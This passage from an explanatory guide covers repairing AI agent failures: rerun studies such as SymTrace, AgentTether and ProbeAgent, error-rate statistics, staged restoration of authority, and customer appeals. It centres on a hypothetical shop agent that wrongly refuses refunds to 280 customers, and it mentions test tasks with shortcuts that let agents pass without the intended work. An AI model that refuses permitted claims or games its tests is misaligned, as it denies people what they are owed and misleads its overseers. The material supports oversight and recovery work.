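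Compensation rarely puts people back exactly where they were. A second e-mail can correct the first, but the customer has already read it. A late refund does not cover the overdraft fee she paid while waiting. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating action. It also warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others. For example, a second agent may already have promised the reserved replacement to somebody else.

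### Checking that the recovery worked

A correction command can succeed without fixing the problem, so Du and colleagues ask operators to record separately the diagnosis, the proposed change, its authorised execution and the verified recovery. In their hypothetical example, a laboratory's computers can't transfer data to shared storage because somebody changed the access settings. An administrator restores the settings and the command succeeds, but an independent test still has to show that data is moving again.

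The same distinction applies to the shop's repayments. If the payment service accepts 280 requests, the shop knows only that it has issued them. Suppose that, a few days later, 271 customers have the money, six payments have come back from closed accounts, and three have no known result. The shop has then compensated 271 people and still has nine cases to resolve.

Sending the three uncertain payments again could pay those customers twice. Du and colleagues recommend asking the service what happened before repeating a request. Giving each payment a fixed reference number also helps if the service uses it to recognise duplicates. They caution, however, that such numbers don't guarantee that an effect happens exactly once. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier systems that a local transaction or replay log alone is not enough to secure effects in outside systems.

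### Rerunning the agent

The simplest response to a failed run is to try again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested how often this works with three frameworks for teams of agents. All the agents used DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, and the 200 tasks involved finding or changing information on websites. The agents' runs produced 536 failures. Up to three fresh attempts per failure, without any guidance, repaired 6.9 per cent of them. The figure was 4.3 per cent when the agents first received their failed answer and had to look for mistakes in it, and 3.7 per cent when they received criticism from a separate agent.

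Some of these repairs succeeded by luck. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but on a rerun one team answered 30 per cent, admitting it was relying on general historical patterns. The answer happened to be right, so the benchmark counted the failure as repaired.

Rerunning can also turn success into failure. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and in 39 cases at least one repetition failed. At most 64 of the original 600 runs had succeeded, so these agents were weak at their tasks, and some of the first successes were probably luck too.

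The researchers' system, SymTrace, intervenes at one step. Fixed rules and a judge model check for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating itself or ignoring an error. SymTrace then replays the run up to that point, adds an instruction aimed at the problem, and lets the agents continue. One intervention repaired 20.2 per cent of the failures, compared with 3.7 per cent for an intervention at a random step. The test can't separate how much of the gain came from choosing a better step and how much from giving a better instruction. All 536 cases were failures, so it also doesn't measure how often SymTrace would disrupt a good run.

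### AgentTether: guidance during the next attempt

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combines a diagnosis of the failed run with supervision of the next one. It reports tests on 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with agents running the model Qwen3.7-max. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a 25-dollar cheque before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and it could not close the account. It then tried the deposit again, still without the amount.

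AgentTether first divides the failed run into units, each with a decision, an action and its result. It links units that follow each other or share information, such as the same order number. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs from other tasks, looks for units that differ from normal work. A second looks for units that differ from the rest of the run. A separate model examines the suspicious parts and writes guidance for the next attempt, while a memory records which problems the agent has solved and which remain.

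During the next attempt, the software checks for repeated calls, departures from the goal and forgotten corrections. When it finds one, it adds a reminder to a tool result or sends the agent a message.

Each method had up to three attempts to repair the 123 tasks that the agent had failed at first:

| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without guidance | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 |
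| Retry with the benchmark's assessment | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Retry with the agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 |
| AgentTether, guidance only | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 |
| AgentTether, guidance and supervision | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 |

Retrying without guidance repaired 88 per cent of the retail failures but only 27 per cent of the banking failures. An agent that usually succeeds at a task has a good chance of recovering on a second attempt, so the 6.9 per cent from SymTrace's tests is not a general rate. Guidance helped most on the difficult banking tasks. The result was similar with GPT-5.4, where the full system repaired 56 of 86 banking failures and unguided retries repaired 15.

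Guidance loses its effect as a run gets longer. Zhao and colleagues followed 173 reruns that received guidance only at the start. By the fifth tool call, 71 per cent had not yet broken any of it, and by the thirteenth, only about half had not. Supervision was meant to solve this problem, and on the banking tasks it repaired 13 runs that guidance alone had not. It also failed to repair three that guidance alone had. In those three, the supervising software intervened about 29 times per task, compared with 11 times in the runs it repaired, and may have blocked a necessary action.

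The test was easier than real operation because the benchmark identified the failed runs for the system, which could start each attempt with a fresh simulated database. A shop often doesn't know that a refusal was wrong, and it can't unsend an e-mail from the first attempt. AgentTether is therefore better evidence about completing a failed task than about undoing its effects.

### Changing the instructions, the tools or the model

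A rerun may help one customer, but the wrong instruction will still be there for the next. The shop should correct the instruction and test the new version on requests the agent wrongly refused and on ones it handled correctly. Otherwise the agent could start making wrong payments instead. The results on fading guidance suggest, though they don't prove, that an agent may also neglect a corrected instruction during a long run.

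A correction that code can express belongs in the tool or its permissions, as payment limits do. A deposit tool, for instance, could read the amount from the cheque's record. Barke and Murali propose checking before deployment whether the agent could reach a high-impact action before it has the necessary evidence. For the shop, this would mean checking whether the agent could reach a refusal without looking up the damage report.

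Another model may perform better, but it can also make the same error. On the banking tasks, Qwen3.7-max failed 83 of 97 at the first attempt and GPT-5.4 failed 86. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 combinations of model and scaffold. Four of nine pairs that differed only in the model's version or in the scaffold shared at least one specific type of failure, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. An operator who moves to a newer version of the same model should therefore test for the old error.

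How much help an agent needs also depends on the model. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied agents that write programs and revise them when conditions change. The programs' own checks missed many failures. When the researchers called the programming agent Codex to repair these anyway, without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 in a video game and all 92 in two other environments. Two weaker models failed to make most such repairs in the one environment where the study compared them. With a strong model, noticing a failure may therefore be harder than repairing it. But unlike a repaired program, which stays repaired until somebody changes it, an agent deciding refunds can still make a different decision on the next run.

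Correcting the diagnosed step also fixes many failed runs, but far from all. In *VERSE* (2026), one correction at that step turned 50.3 per cent of 298 failed runs into successes, and allowing up to five corrections raised this to 67.1 per cent.

### Testing for the same error in new cases

An agent that now handles the original case correctly may still fail on similar ones. ProbeAgent, which Huang and colleagues presented in November 2026, creates similar cases and diagnoses failures, but does not repair them.

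After a failed run, a model proposes which action was wrong or missing and what condition triggered the error. Suppose an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report. ProbeAgent writes new tasks that also require a saved result but use different data or subject matter, such as a database query. The same agent attempts each task up to three times, and a judge model decides whether the error has recurred.

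Writing fair test tasks proved difficult. In 1,451 attempts, automatic checks rejected 349 tasks, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed the automatic checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

The researchers tested 119 explanations:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks | 20 |
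| It recurred in some tasks, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none of three or more tasks | 48 |
| The agent attempted fewer than three tasks | 25 |

The 48 errors that did not recur may have been specific to the original task, but some may just be rare. An error that occurs in 7 per cent of runs has a 52 per cent chance of not appearing in nine runs. Conversely, ProbeAgent counts a task as showing the error if it appears in any of the three attempts, so an error that occurs in 31 per cent of runs would be counted in about two-thirds of tasks.

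The shop can use the same method, testing the agent before and after the repair on refund claims for a broken lamp from the summer sale, torn shoes bought with a discount code and a cracked plate from the outlet section. It should also include claims that the agent ought to refuse, such as one for an undamaged sale item returned too late. If the agent wrongly refuses the first three claims before the repair and pays them afterwards, while still refusing the late return, the repair has probably addressed the general problem.

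### How many clean runs justify renewed authority

Even a long series of successful tests leaves room for error. If an agent errs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of 300 independent runs without an error is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that the test cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The agent may therefore still be wrong as often as about once in a hundred runs. One error in 300 runs would raise this upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. Far fewer runs are enough to show that the repair lowered the error rate. If the rate were still 7 per cent, 42 runs without an error would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

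These figures apply only to tasks like those tested. Results from 300 requests about damaged lamps are weak evidence of how the agent will handle orders from abroad, and running ten requests thirty times each covers fewer cases than running 300 different requests. After a change of model, tools or instructions, the old results no longer describe the agent in use.

### Returning authority in stages

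Du and colleagues recommend progressive autonomy for scientific work, in which a user first asks the agent for a plan, then approves particular actions and inspects the results. They offer this as advice from practice and did not measure its effect. The shop could apply it as follows:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record a proposed decision that employees can't see until they have made their own | After 300 varied cases without a wrong proposal |
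| 2 | Pay refunds up to 20 dollars, while employees decide larger refunds and all refusals | After a month without a serious error in daily random checks |
| 3 | Pay refunds up to 200 dollars and refuse clear cases, with random checks and an appeal to an employee | It stays here while the checks remain satisfactory |

In the first stage, employees decide before they see the agent's proposal because people asked to approve an agent's requests tend to say yes. In the second stage, the payment limit protects the shop. At about 190 requests a day and an error rate of 1 per cent, wrong payments would cost it at most about 40 dollars on an average day. The original fault was that the agent wrongly refused customers, and the limit doesn't prevent that, so employees keep control of refusals for longer.

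The owner should write down in advance what will send the agent back a stage, such as one more wrong refusal of a damaged sale item. Without a written rule, the owner may be tempted to dismiss each new error as an exception. The owner should also approve each promotion separately.

### Notice, appeal and incident reports

If one in ten of the 280 wrongly refused customers complains, the shop will hear from 28 and could easily overlook the other 252. It should write to every affected customer it finds and explain which decision was wrong, what it has paid and how to claim for further losses. The customer shouldn't have to prove again that her lamp arrived broken if the photograph is already in her file.

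An appeal needs to go to an employee who can change the decision, not back to the same agent. The employee should examine the customer's order before reading the agent's explanation. For some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. A shop can offer the same rights for ordinary refunds even when the law doesn't require it, and the appeals will help it find errors that its random checks miss.

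An incident report should give the times, the cause as far as it is known, the actions taken and the losses that remain. It should also give the number of decisions examined, which public reports usually omit. If an agent has deleted personal data, the GDPR may require the operator to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. For serious incidents with high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers up to 15 days to report.

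Openness can increase people's trust without making it more accurate. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with advice from a model. Showing the model's confidence helped them judge when to rely on the model, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether it was right or wrong. Neither experiment tested reports of past errors, so the results may not apply to incident reports.

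A shop can measure how an incident report affects its own employees by testing them on past cases whose correct decisions it knows. Suppose that before reading the report, employees accept 95 per cent of the agent's correct proposals and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. If they accept 97 and 90 per cent afterwards, they trust the agent more but catch only half as many errors. If they accept 93 and 50 per cent, they trust it slightly less when it is right but catch two and a half times as many errors.
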